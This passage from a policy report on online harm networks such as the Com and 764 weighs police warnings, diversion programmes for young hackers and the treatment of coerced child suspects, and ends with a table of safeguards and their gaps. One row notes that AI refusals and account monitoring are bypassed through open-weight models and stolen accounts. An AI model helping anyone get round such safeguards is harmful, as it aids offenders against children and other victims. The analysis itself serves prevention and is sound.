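The comparison with the US was not a randomised trial, so something else may explain part of the difference. Buyers of booter services also resemble the Com's newcomers more than its leaders. Many buyers may not have known they were breaking the law, whereas a member who coerces a child surely knows. Some members would probably boast about a police warning. Flowers received one in person and attacked TfL anyway. His case shows that the approach can fail, but a single case can't show how often it does.

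There is even less evidence on programmes for young hackers. Britain has Cyber Choices, and the Netherlands has Hack_Right, which can include work with a technology company. A study of Hack_Right by Schiks and colleagues was qualitative, so it cannot show whether the programme reduces reoffending. These programmes offer a legal use for technical skill, but a member who stays in a harassment network for the friends and the audience also needs another group. Police could learn more by randomly varying how soon they visit a young suspect, or whether a mentor comes too, and comparing reoffending rates.

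Many suspects are also victims. Europol describes minors in both roles, and groups may blackmail a child into recruiting or abusing others. Police who treat such a child only as an offender may lose a witness and confirm the blackmailer's warning that nobody would help. In Britain, the Modern Slavery Act 2015 gives some exploited people a defence for crimes they committed because of the exploitation, but the Crime and Policing Act 2026 excludes the offence covering abuse-image generators from this defence. A child coerced into keeping such a tool would have to rely on other defences or on a prosecutor's discretion.

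It is probably best to divide cases by harm and coercion instead of by age. Police should respond quickly to a first swatting or minor hack, because a teenager who hears nothing for two years learns that he can commit the crime without being punished. The response should be a warning, a mentor and contact with the parents, with custody kept mainly for people who persist or who coerce others. More arrests would probably deter members better than longer sentences would. The FBI is investigating more than 500 people over 764 and its offshoots, according to Kapko, but a member who doesn't expect to be one of them has little reason to care whether the sentence is 40 years or 77.

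### Which limiting input each safeguard restores

| Safeguard | Limiting input it restores | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and account monitoring | Technical skill and time | Open-weight models and stolen accounts |
| Age checks on AI tools | Access to the tool | Adult members and borrowed accounts |
| Consent checks and calling limits for voice tools | A convincing voice | Offenders who use their own voice |
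| Limits and laws on image tools | The victim's trust, needed for a first image | Tools that people have already downloaded |
| SIM-transfer rules | An insider at the phone company | Employees who take bribes or lose their logins |
| Call-backs and in-person password resets | The real employee's phone or presence | A stolen number, or staff who make exceptions |
| Removing addresses from data brokers | Personal information | Leaked databases |
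| Checks on suspected hoax calls | The operator's and officers' belief | Real emergencies that look like hoaxes |
| Message limits and signal sharing | Access to a child | Offenders the child already knows |
| Image matching and removal duties | An audience for the image | Private messages and services that don't take part |
| Tracing cryptocurrency payments | A way to cash out | Members who want status, not money |
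| Arrests, warnings and diversion | Nerve and willing accomplices | Members who enjoy the risk or act under threat |
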